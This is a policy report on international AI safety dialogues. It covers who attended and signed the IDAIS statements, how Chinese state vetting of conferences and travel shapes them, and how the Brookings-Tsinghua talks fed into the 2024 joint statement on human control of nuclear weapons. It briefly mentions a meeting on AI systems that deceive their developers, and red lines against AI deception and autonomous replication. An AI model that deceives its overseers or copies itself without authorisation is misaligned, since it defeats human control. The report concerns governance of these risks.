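According to FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the event again had two stages. Scientists and governance experts spent the first half on the statement, then presented it to policy experts who joined for the rest. The organisers' history adds that the policymakers arrived on the second day and that the whole group discussed how countries might work together to carry out the proposals.

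Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), a Chinese version of the organisers' account, identifies three of the people who came on the second day: Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former judge on California's Supreme Court; and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the committee that writes European technical standards for AI. None of the three held a government post, so the scientists in Venice were not addressing an audience of ministers.

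All three also signed the statement. The organisers' accounts do not show whether they accepted a finished text or asked for changes first, but they could have refused to sign until a sentence was changed. The Chinese officials in Beijing did not sign, so they lacked that leverage. Venice is therefore a weaker example than Beijing of scientists settling a text before policymakers saw it.

Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, took part remotely, as did three of the Chinese participants: Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who specialises in AI governance, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A convenor can control who enters a room in Venice but cannot know who else is listening alongside a participant in Beijing.

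### Shanghai, July 2025

The Shanghai meeting ran from July 22 to 25, 2025, and dealt with AI systems that deceive the people who build and use them. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The scientists held technical discussions and agreed on a statement, then presented it to senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies. The order was the same as in Beijing, though the organisers don't say which day the officials came.

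The timing probably made it easier to get senior people to come, because China's main AI event, the World AI Conference, opened in Shanghai the next day with a speech by Premier Li Qiang. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the conference as a hub for side workshops and policy dialogues. But the timing also means that anyone tracing an official's later remark to IDAIS has to rule out all the other conversations about AI safety in the city that week.

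### London, April 2026

The most recent meeting took place at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, from April 17 to 19, 2026. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the Safe AI Forum organised it with the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. The meeting was about cyberattacks and biological attacks that AI makes easier for terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups.

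Both that account and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) attribute the statement to the scientists and governance experts present, who drafted and signed it over the three days. Neither mentions a session with policymakers. The organisers featured such sessions prominently in their accounts of Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, so London probably either didn't have one or had one that its hosts kept private. Dropping the practice in London would be strange, because the statement warns that groups with very little capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and it asks governments to do much of the work of preventing the damage.

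On this evidence, the only serving officials IDAIS has briefed as a group at its meetings are Chinese. The two meetings in Britain seem to have had no policy session, and the guests the organisers named in Venice held no government posts. IDAIS has not met in the United States, and none of these accounts mentions an American official. A convenor who copied the Beijing format without arranging an equivalent session in Washington would reproduce the kind of imbalance that hindered the initiatives Çuhadar studied.

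### Signatories in public posts

The organisers present IDAIS as a gathering of leading scientists. The signatory lists give a rough check on whether anyone in the first stage worked for a government. The organisers' history shows who signed at the first three meetings, and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the Shanghai signatories with their posts. The table covers these four meetings and leaves out people whose only link to the state is a research job at a public university, academy or laboratory.

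| Meeting | Signatories | People in or close to public posts | Serving official? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 20 | Karine Perset, acting head of the division for AI at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | No. She serves an intergovernmental body |
| Beijing, 2024 | 25 | Kwok-Yan Lam, a professor whose centre later became Singapore's AI safety institute | Probably not at the time |
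| Venice, 2024 | 32 | Ong Chen Hui, assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | Yes |
| | | Kwok-Yan Lam, by then head of Singapore's AI safety institute | Disputable |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | Wei Kai, director of the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Disputable |
| | | Hu Naying, senior business executive at the same institute | Disputable |

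Six of the 109 signatures belong to people in the table, and only one, Ong's, clearly belongs to a serving official. She works for Singapore's telecommunications and media regulator.

A participant's status can change quickly, as Lam's did. He works for Nanyang Technological University, and Singapore made his Digital Trust Centre its AI safety institute in May 2024, two months after he signed in Beijing. That November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) counted Singapore's among its "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". Lam was still a university professor, not a civil servant, but by the Venice meeting he was doing a job that a civil servant would do in Britain or the United States.

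Wei and Hu, from CAICT, are the hardest to classify. They signed the statement alongside the scientists, before or apart from the meeting at which the scientists presented it to "senior Chinese officials". The organisers therefore evidently did not count them among the officials, though a foreign participant might have.

These people would not all have had the same effect on candor. Singapore's regulator can't delay a Chinese company's chatbot, and China isn't a member of the OECD, so a Chinese researcher had little to fear from Ong or Perset except that a careless remark might get around. The Chinese company founders who signed the same statement, including the head of the AI security firm RealAI and a co-founder of the model developer StepFun, had much more reason to be careful around the CAICT staff. If anyone's presence held back discussion during drafting, it was most likely that of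 the CAICT staff, although nothing suggests that they tried to hold it back.

The same two people could also help spread ideas from IDAIS. Both hold posts in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association of Chinese companies, where Hu chairs a group on AI security governance. In early 2024, CAICT was using the alliance's safety committee to collect examples of good practice on advanced AI from Chinese industry and academia. Someone in Hu's position can present an idea from an IDAIS statement to companies without waiting for a ministry to act.

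The signatory lists have several weaknesses as evidence. The Beijing list calls Hinton a Nobel laureate, though he won the prize months after that meeting, so the organisers have updated the lists since the meetings, and a person's listed post may be newer than the signature. The two versions of the lists differ by one name for each of the first three meetings. Fu Ying and a few others are listed without any post.

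The list of signatories doesn't include everyone who took part. The organisers name Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent participant in Shanghai, but he isn't on the list. An official could likewise have been present for the drafting without appearing on it.

"Scientists only" is therefore not quite accurate, less because of officials than because the signatories also include company chief executives, an investor, a former head of state, governance scholars and the organisers' own staff. Scientists lead the meetings, policy specialists help them write, and serving officials rarely sign. As this report uses the term, Venice was a Track 1.5 meeting because Ong took part. Beijing and Shanghai were too, if their sessions with Chinese officials count, though their drafting stages may have been Track 2.

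### Whether British officials signed in Beijing

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from shortly after the Beijing meeting, includes "UK government officials" among the 24 signatories. If this is right, serving officials of a Western government signed the red lines, and Beijing would be a poor example of a statement without official signatures.

The published lists contain no such people. Two of the Beijing signatories, Robert Trager and Toby Ord, are listed with posts at Oxford University, and nobody is listed with a post in the British government. One version of the list has exactly 24 names, the same as Concordia's total, and the other adds only McGurk's. If the organisers later removed names at the officials' request, they would have had to add the same number of others to reach these totals.

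More likely, British officials attended without signing, or the newsletter's writers misread somebody's affiliation. A copy of the list saved in March 2024 would settle the question. Without one, it seems best to count no British officials among the signatories and leave open whether any were at the meeting.

### What the organisers and founders report about influence

Claims that IDAIS has influenced governments come mostly from people who run it. The organisers reported that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", but they had an interest in reporting a warm reception and didn't name any person or ministry that had expressed it. They reported no promises of action, and said the discussion focused on the need for international cooperation, which is much easier for an official to support than a particular limit on Chinese companies.

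In September 2024, Zhang Ya-Qin made the stronger claim that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS's results and statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for policies and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know what Chinese policymakers read, but he is also one of IDAIS's four founders, and he didn't name a policy. If he meant statements that were already public, he can only have meant those from Oxford and Beijing, and the older of the two had been out for less than a year.

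Some Chinese policies from those months would fit his description. Tobin mentions a Communist Party meeting in July 2024 that called for a system to regulate AI safety, and a safety framework that an influential technical standards group published that September. But the dates alone show very little, because Chinese officials were worried about losing control of AI before IDAIS existed. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations called on the Security Council floor for ensuring that mankind can "press the stop button at critical moments". His statement appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements compiled by MIRI, an American research group that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

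Showing influence would therefore require more specific evidence than official concern about control. A Chinese regulation that adopted one of the Beijing red lines in similar words would suggest influence, and an official's account of where the provision came from would be much stronger evidence.

### Traces outside the organisers' accounts

The clearest documented case of officials hearing the scientists' conclusions is from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, the intergovernmental meeting that followed Bletchley. Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, spoke in the ministers' session about ten weeks after the scientists had agreed on five red lines in Beijing. In the remarks that Concordia AI published, he suggested that governments draw inspiration from the red lines, and he gave deception and autonomous replication as examples. It is unclear whether any minister acted on them.

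Two signatories also spoke publicly about AI safety soon after the Beijing meeting. On March 19, 2024, Xue Lan told a Chinese magazine that countries should agree on "bottom lines" for AI safety, much as they have global rules for aviation safety. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, called for preventing AI from crossing red lines at the China Development Forum, where senior Chinese officials meet foreign experts and business leaders. Concordia thought these were probably each man's strongest public statements on AI safety.

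Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology who had represented China at Bletchley, spoke at the forum on March 24, two weeks after the scientists met. He said that AI could threaten humanity's common interests, but Concordia found no new official position in his remarks. Two weeks is too short for a government to change its policy, so this counts only slightly against IDAIS's influence. It does suggest that the enthusiasm in Beijing, if the organisers reported it correctly, was for a general direction and didn't mean the ministries were about to announce a decision.

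The Beijing statement called for spending more than a third of AI research funds on safety. Zhang Hongjiang, one of its signatories, suggested at least 10% or 15% when speaking for himself that month. An official who heard both figures would have learned that a signatory might accept much less than the statement called for.

Later assessments by outsiders make broader claims. The ITU report says that Track 2 statements, such as those from Oxford and Beijing, informed later official negotiations, but that passage doesn't identify a negotiation or a provision. A more helpful study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), describes China's AI safety association as a victory for a group of Chinese policy entrepreneurs who had long warned about catastrophic risks, and as a demonstration that ideas about AI safety from abroad can spread into a different political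 system.

Their explanation makes it plausible that IDAIS contributed, since the series brings prominent Chinese experts together with the foreign scientists who hold these ideas. But the same experts also read foreign research, attend other conferences and advise the government at home. Guest also wrote the 2023 guide for convenors with Heide, so the study has some connection to the series. Estimating what IDAIS itself added would require asking the Chinese experts when they first took up a particular proposal and checking their answers against what they had published before October 2023.

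Suspicion between the two governments limits what any of these channels can achieve. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at Carnegie who did not take part in the dialogue, told Tobin that each country worries that if it slows down for safety, the other will race ahead. Even an official who supports a red line may advise her minister not to adopt it first.

All the documented evidence of IDAIS's influence involves people outside government. Tse took the red lines to Seoul, although he isn't listed among the Beijing signatories, and Xue and Zhang Hongjiang spoke as experts. None of them needed the second-day session with officials to do this. That session may have mattered a great deal inside Chinese ministries, but so far the only public evidence that it did comes from its organizers.

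## Chinese host institutions and state vetting

The Chinese state is still involved in a meeting in Beijing or Shanghai when the convenor doesn't invite officials. The hosts have close ties to the state, and organisers at leading Chinese universities need higher-level approval before announcing an international meeting. Chinese academics also need permission to attend dialogues abroad, and some have to write a report when they return. Excluding officials can therefore do less to protect candor than its proponents usually assume, and the effect depends on where the meeting takes place.

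### The institutions

The state-funded Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) hosted the scientists in March 2024. Guest and colleagues think it arguably has no American equivalent. BAAI also builds advanced models, so its staff attend such a meeting both as hosts and as developers to whom a red line would apply.

The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory hosted the July 2025 IDAIS meeting in Shanghai. The institute's dean, Andrew Yao, is one of IDAIS's founders, while the laboratory has ties to the ministries through its director, who chairs the national standards group described earlier.

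CAICT matters mainly for the participants it sends, who are about as close to the industry ministry as a convenor can get without inviting its officials.

Tsinghua University, which is under the Education Ministry, has two centres that work on AI dialogues. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is Brookings's partner, and the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) works on rules for AI. The centres share some leaders. Xiao Qian is deputy director of CISS and a vice dean of I-AIIG, so a convenor who approaches both may end up talking to the same person. I-AIIG is used to hosting officials. Its *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) reports that the institute's July forum at the World AI Conference, the fourth in four years, drew more than 300 people from governments, United Nations agencies, universities and companies.

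For a dialogue, who supervises a host probably matters more than who funds it, because permission for meetings and trips comes from above.

### How a meeting in China gets approved

China's cabinet, the State Council, decides whether to approve the most important international conferences held in the country, and ministries and provinces decide on the rest. Universities can't approve their own, according to China University of Mining and Technology's *在华举办国际会议管理办法的实施细则*, an undated set of rules drawn from Education Ministry documents. The South China Morning Post's *China’s restrictions on overseas academic exchanges ‘could harm policy’* reports that six universities, including Peking University, had this power from 2001 until 2007.

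The most detailed published procedure is Tsinghua University's *国际会议正式报批管理*, a guide for staff who want to hold an international meeting. It applies whenever the university hosts or co-hosts a meeting in China with participants from two or more countries, so it covers even a small dialogue between Chinese and American scientists.

1. An academic fills in a form with the topics, the schedule, the sources of money and the names of everyone attending, with their employers and posts. The academic must declare any secret or sensitive subject and explain how the conference papers will refer to Taiwan.
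2. Within the department, a foreign affairs officer, the head of foreign affairs and the head of secrecy review the application.
3. The university's international office reviews it and can ask other offices, such as the propaganda department, to sign as well.
4. The international office sends it to the authority above the university. For an ordinary meeting, it must arrive at least three months before the organiser plans to announce the event.
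5. The organiser receives a letter of approval. Until then, no department may promise to hold the meeting.

If an overseas non-governmental organisation takes part or pays, as the Safe AI Forum would, the organiser must also describe that organisation in the application and file a separate notice before the meeting. The organiser must apply again if the theme, place or date changes.

The organiser also signs a pledge to check the papers and participants beforehand, follow what speakers say during the meeting, and promptly report any leak or sensitive content to the university's secrecy and international offices. Even at a Tsinghua meeting with no officials, then, someone in the room has a written duty to monitor the discussion and report such content to the secrecy office. That duty doesn't cover every frank remark, but the procedure doesn't define "sensitive", and a cautious speaker will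 interpret it broadly.

Peking University's *北京大学关于在华举办国际学术会议的规定* (2022) gives the Communist Party an explicit role in vetting conferences. The party head of the organising department helps review each proposal for ideology and secrecy as well as academic merit. The university's propaganda department also signs, and the Education Ministry issues the final approval. Scientific societies have a similar system. They must submit each foreign guest's name, nationality, employer, post and role at the meeting under the China Association for Science and Technology's *中国科协国际合作部关于进一步规范在华举办国际会议申报工作的通知* (2023), a notice marked as not for public release.

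The rules vary. In Jiangsu province, according to Nanjing Forestry University's *在我省举办国际会议界定标准*, a meeting with participants from only two countries doesn't go through the procedure for international conferences, but at the mining university it needs the Education Ministry's approval. Scientific meetings there with fewer than 30 foreign guests and no sensitive political questions can skip the annual plan, though they still need advance approval. A dialogue the size of IDAIS might qualify for this exemption if the ministry accepted that red lines for AI are a scientific subject.

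These university rules don't bind BAAI or the two Shanghai institutions. Those institutions presumably applied for approval to a city government or another ministry under the same two-level system, but the university procedures are only a rough guide to what IDAIS's hosts had to submit.

### Foreign officials are harder to invite than Chinese ones

Chinese university rules make it difficult for a convenor to solve one-sided attendance by inviting officials from both countries. Under the 2019 conference procedure of Peking University's School of International Studies, *国关学院关于举办涉外会议的申报、审批流程*, organisers should not "in principle" invite serving foreign officials, foreign military personnel, ambassadors or former political leaders. An organiser who really needs to invite one must write separately to the university and the Education Ministry.

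At Tsinghua, a conference counts as "major" if a foreign guest is or was a vice-minister or above, and it then needs at least four months' notice instead of three. Former heads of state also count, so the Venice meeting, which Mary Robinson attended, would have been a major conference if Tsinghua had hosted it. The mining university's rules class American and European legislators as sensitive guests, and the Education Ministry must consult the Foreign Ministry or another ministry in writing before approving a meeting with them.

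The Tsinghua procedure has no comparable hurdle for most Chinese officials. Organisers must declare "Party and state leaders", a term for the country's most senior leaders, but they would list a division head from the industry ministry like any other participant. A convenor who tells a university host to invite officials from both sides or from neither may find that inviting neither is the only practical option. If IDAIS's hosts in Beijing and Shanghai faced similar rules, that would help explain why all the officials they reported were Chinese.

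### Permission to travel

Holding the dialogue outside China avoids the conference rules, but Chinese participants still need permission to travel. According to Michigan Public (2022), the Education Ministry has required academics since 2016 to get their university's approval for every overseas trip and collaboration. The British Council described that year's reforms as a relaxation, because academics had often waited a long time for ministry approval to travel. Both accounts can be right if responsibility for approval moved from the ministries to the universities.

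The reforms covered academics but not government officials. East China Normal University's *华东师范大学关于加强和改进教学科研人员因公临时出国管理办法* (2016), which implements the central guidance, likewise treats academic trips differently from other official travel, while keeping both under party leadership. It may therefore be easier for a Chinese professor than a Chinese official to attend a meeting in Oxford or Venice.

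Tsinghua has two procedures for staff taking short working trips abroad. Under *教职工短期因公出国（境）计划报备*, a member of staff files a plan, which two people in the department and then the international office must approve. Under *教职工短期因公出国（境）任务申请*, the traveller then applies for the trip and attends a safety briefing. They must hand in their official passport within seven days of returning and a trip report within a month. People with access to classified information also sign a secrecy pledge before they leave and fill in a record of the visit afterwards.

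Joining by video, as three Chinese participants did for the Venice meeting, doesn't necessarily avoid the need for permission. In August 2020 Peking University told staff and students to seek approval at least 15 days before any online conference with a foreign host. HRIC (2020), a human rights group that translated the notice, saw it as a threat to academic freedom. Scholars in mainland China told Times Higher Education that it wasn't a major change from existing practice (*Elite Chinese institution puts limits on joining foreign webinars*, 2020). According to the South China Morning Post, some institutes require their experts to get approval before meeting foreign counterparts even inside China.

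### Advice and exit bans for people who build AI

The evidence on staff of private AI companies comes mostly from news reports with anonymous sources. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Timsina (2025) summarised the story for Reuters in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, writing that officials feared travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. GZERO Media (2025) reported that there was no formal ban, only warnings from officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai. People who travelled had to report in detail on their contacts afterwards, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct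 AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*.

By May 2026 the advice had reportedly become a requirement for some people. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that staff doing advanced AI work at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before any overseas trip.

The State Council (2026) followed in July with a published regulation on exit and entry. Article 4 lets ministries bar a citizen from leaving China for breaking technology export rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit on the ban, and under Article 6 the authorities need not tell the person about it if doing so could affect national security.

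The regulation, which took effect on September 15, 2026, is narrower than some headlines suggested. *841 号令深度解读* (Song and Guan, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, points out that it creates no general requirement for permission to leave the country. A ban under the technology clause also requires a violation. But a researcher might reasonably wonder whether explaining an unpublished training method to foreigners counts as exporting technology. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how China uses these powers only once there are cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

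### Whether vetting makes it pointless to exclude officials

One reading of all this is that excluding officials gains a convenor little candor and means that nobody from a ministry hears the argument. The state has already had a chance to influence who comes and what they discuss, and it can learn afterwards what happened. Vetting can also stop scholars from attending at all, and excluding officials does nothing to reverse that. In 2022 Michigan Public reported that Chinese scholars had been unable to take part in international conferences, and an academic said that topics that had once seemed nonpolitical were no longer permissible.

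On the opposite reading, approving a trip is very different from listening to a conversation. Suppose a Tsinghua professor tells a meeting in Oxford that Chinese rules on testing AI models are too weak. An official in the room hears the remark in the professor's own words and sees which Chinese colleagues nod. Without an official there, the ministry depends on what the travellers report later, and the professor can leave the remark out of her own trip report. A colleague might still mention it, but probably in less detail.

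Excluding officials should do less to encourage candor at a meeting on a Chinese campus than at one abroad, because the organiser there may already have to monitor the speakers. IDAIS invited Chinese officials only to meetings in China, where their presence probably inhibited discussion least, but it may have done so only for convenience.

The best public evidence that Chinese scholars can speak for themselves is their published work. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, first published in Foreign Policy on August 31, 2026, Xiao writes that China has not publicly set a clear agenda for its new official talks with the United States, which lets the Americans shape many of the proposed topics. She also asks for safe venues, online or in third countries, where experts can disagree openly without political or regulatory consequences for themselves or their employers.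 She adds that researchers shouldn't have to worry that attending will make future travel harder. She doesn't say whether these risks come from the Chinese or the American government, and her wording fits both.

CISS put the article on its website three days later, with a Chinese translation, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*. The translation keeps the criticism of Beijing but softens it a little by adding "to a certain extent" to the claim that the United States shapes the narrative and the agenda. The change may be a translator's habit, but a centre at a state university was still willing to publish the criticism in both languages.

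*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, collects the views of several other Chinese experts and notes that these views don't reflect official policy. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, called in January for China and the US to revive their AI talks, about four months before their presidents agreed to do so. Sun Chenghao of CISS said that a total ban on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons was unrealistic and that the two countries should agree on red lines instead.

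These statements depart only modestly from the government's position. A Chinese diplomat might well share Xiao's complaint that the Americans are setting the agenda, and there is little risk in calling for talks that one's own government may already want. All three experts also spoke or published where officials could hear or read them, which weakens the case for excluding officials. Their statements show that Chinese scholars have some room to differ from their government, even without officials being excluded.

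Evidence for excluding officials would have to come from remarks that scholars make in private but would not repeat in public, and the Chatham House Rule makes these hard for outsiders to study.

The answer probably also differs between participants. Established professors like Xiao can publish mild criticism under their own names. A company researcher who needs a ministry's approval for the next trip has more to lose if the wrong person is listening, and the travel restrictions since 2025 have increased that risk. For that researcher, the presence of officials in general matters less than the presence of someone from the body that approves their travel or product. A convenor may be able to keep that official out even if they can't keep the Chinese state out entirely.

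### Why a Chinese host may want officials there

Many Chinese hosts have their own reasons to invite officials, including protection from blame. Under the China Association for Science and Technology's notice, whoever holds a meeting is responsible for it, and the head of the organisation that applies bears the main responsibility, including for ideological security. The organisation must also sign a pledge to control the risks. If someone later complains that a dialogue gave away secrets or embarrassed the country, the host can point out that a ministry's representative was there and raised no objection. An official's presence could even relax a host who might otherwise steer the conversation away from anything doubtful.

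Officials also bring status. The speakers at I-AIIG's 2026 forum included a former president of Mongolia and the head of the United Nations Development Programme, and the institute presented the event as proof of its standing as an international platform. But hosts have reason not to invite very senior officials. The State Council must approve a conference to which a university invites Party and state leaders, and the mining university tells its staff that, in principle, they shouldn't invite the Education Ministry's leaders either. The ideal guest is probably an official senior enough to reassure people whose attendance doesn't move the meeting into a different approval category.

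Access to ministries is the reason that matters most for transmission. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: companies, universities and specialist groups understand the most advanced AI, but governments have the power to act. She calls for more systematic channels between them. For a Chinese institute, a dialogue with famous foreign scientists is a good chance to open one, because an official who might not come to hear a local professor may come to hear Yoshua Bengio. A foreign convenor who insists on excluding officials may therefore be asking the host to give up much of what it hoped to gain.

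Hosts and foreign convenors could agree to admit officials only after the discussion, as IDAIS did. The host would still gain status and access from the officials' attendance, and the officials would not hear the drafting. But the host would not get much protection, because the officials would be less able to vouch for what the scientists had discussed without them.

### Clearance and scrutiny in the West

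Western participants also face constraints. Guest and colleagues warn that an institution may refuse to let its people attend if it fears they will reveal technical insights to a rival. They also expect some outsiders to see meetings with Chinese experts as improper dealings with an adversary, which could damage a participant's career or credibility.

The American government has also restricted contact between Chinese officials and American academics. Under Mike Pompeo, the State Department told Chinese diplomats to give notice before official meetings with American universities and research institutions, as Delaney and Churchill reported. It later required senior Chinese diplomats to get permission before visiting a campus, according to Fromer's *Chinese diplomats must get approval to visit US universities*. The department presented these measures as a response to China's treatment of American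 diplomats, who needed permission to meet academics there. Under rules like these, a convenor would need the host government's consent to include a Chinese diplomat in a dialogue at an American university, or an American diplomat in one at a Chinese university.

Employers probably limit what most Western scientists say more than governments do. An American AI company may tell its researchers not to discuss unreleased models, and that restriction applies whether or not a government official is present.

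## Western convenors who brief governments from outside the room

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. They keep serving officials out of the meetings and pass the results to governments largely through former officials. Brookings claims some credit for the November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If the claim is right, this is the best example so far of an AI dialogue influencing governments without serving officials in the room. But the two governments had been negotiating over that statement for more than a year, and their own diplomacy explains most of the agreement.

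### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

Several participants described the dialogue's history at a public Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, recalled that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race, but the two sides had very few ways to discuss the subject. He also thought a new norm would be easier to establish between two countries first and could then spread, as he believes norms on nuclear weapons did. Xiao Qian of CISS said Brookings approached Fu Ying, the former vice-minister, after an AI session at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019.

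Fu led the Chinese side in the early rounds. Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* reports that her American counterpart was John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan and was then president of Brookings. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Fu and Allen (2020) counted three day-long dialogues in the first 15 months. Colin Kahl, an under secretary of defense in the Biden administration, later took over the American delegation. Most of the participants who have spoken publicly are security policy specialists, so this is less of a scientists' meeting than IDAIS.

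The teams meet in third countries, though they met online during the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have paid for the meetings. The Berggruen Institute also co-hosted IDAIS in Venice.

In the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other before the meeting. Meserole thought the most useful ones were about how AI systems fail. If American officials believe that the Chinese military doesn't understand these failures and will deploy AI anyway, they have a reason to cut corners themselves, and the same is true in reverse. A memo showing that the other side's experts do understand these failures weakens that argument, and participants could take it home and use it against colleagues who wanted to deploy military AI quickly.

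Scenarios helped people get away from their prepared remarks. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. When the group met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. The two delegations also took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices showed Schneider something of what each side feared.

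The third method was a glossary. Dong Ting of CISS said that the group used terms such as "meaningful human control" to find out where the two sides saw risks differently, without needing to agree on a definition. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams compared definitions that each government's agencies had published. This is a clever way to bring official positions into a meeting that no officials attend.

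This approach works only where a government has published something. Schneider told the webinar that the United States had issued policies on military AI and that the group was still waiting for similar ones from China. When a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches compared, nobody answered at first. Schneider then explained that no one there could speak for either military. A serving officer might have been able to say more, though perhaps only what was already public.

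Meserole also credited the group's privacy and its dinners. The group deliberately kept a low profile at first, although Fu and Allen wrote publicly about the talks in December 2020. The friendships participants had formed in person helped when the pandemic forced the talks online.

### How the two governments hear about it

Participants have said much less about how their conclusions reach governments. Brookings wrote that the teams worked discreetly, in part to help the two governments become confident enough to deal with each other directly. In the spring of 2024, a few weeks before the first official talks on AI, Brookings published a list of what the teams had agreed on and suggested topics for the officials, including cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids. CISS can also reach the Chinese government through the research that the foreign ministry and other ministries commission from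 it.

R. David Edelman, a participant who has worked in the American government, said in the Brookings podcast recorded in Geneva that a Track 2 dialogue helps officials because governments have "total deniability" about what it produces, so they can adopt some of it and ignore the rest. He said officials also have no time for a hundred hours of discussion on one subject. A Track 2 dialogue can never claim better access than a Track 1 meeting, he added, so it has to offer better ideas.

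None of these accounts describes a particular briefing, including which office received it and what anyone there did next. The spring 2024 advice is a partial test, and the result isn't encouraging. Ryan Hass, who now directs Brookings' China centre, later called the official talks "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The dialogue's members had practised agreeing on what to discuss for over four years, but they evidently couldn't pass that on to the officials in time.

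### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that day that the two countries had never said this together (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

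By spring 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already reached the same position, that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. Schneider recalled that the group included nuclear use in its first attempt at scenarios, and that she was a little surprised to find people ready to talk about it.

People connected with the dialogue claim different amounts of credit. At the webinar, Kahl said the principle was one of the things the teams had agreed on, and that they were proud the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, the founder of the Minderoo Foundation, traced the progress to the glossary. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* claims that five years of discussion in the dialogue laid the groundwork for the decision. Xiao made no such claim at the webinar, where she said tension between the two countries had limited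 the group's progress.

Forrest's version is the least likely. The teams published the glossary in August 2024, at least nine months into the official negotiation, and none of the first six terms they discussed was specifically about nuclear weapons.

The American government had also adopted the principle well before 2024. Paul Scharre, an AI expert at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) that the United States had pledged in 2022 to keep a human involved in any use of nuclear weapons. In June 2023 Sullivan announced that the White House would seek a global accord on the subject, according to the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The dialogue had existed since 2019 and could have influenced the 2022 pledge, but the government could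 equally have influenced the dialogue. Kahl came to the dialogue from the administration that made the pledge.

The Americans tried to get China to say this jointly with them at the presidents' summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, but failed. Biden's aides said Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official, according to a New York Times report quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. The State Department was still pressing both China and Russia on the point in May 2024, TechCentral reported. The former diplomat Jay Kimmel, in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, mentions that the American and Chinese governments had a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024.

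A Track 2 dialogue could have helped here. An American negotiator who knew that well-connected Chinese experts accepted the principle would have had reason to think that China was objecting to a joint statement with the United States, and might eventually agree to one. The Chinese experts could also have told their own ministries that the proposal wasn't a trick. But the Americans had other clues, since Chinese representatives had been showing signs of interest in keeping AI out of nuclear command even before Woodside, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).

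The experts' agreement was not enough to move the Chinese government. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that China had refused only weeks or months earlier to join an international text from Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Asked what had changed, Sullivan replied that he couldn't speak for China's decision-making. The statement took more than a year to negotiate, as he recalled in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He later wrote that the Chinese are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing with the United States would have exposed a difference between China and Russia. A dialogue between American and Chinese experts could do little about Russia's opposition.

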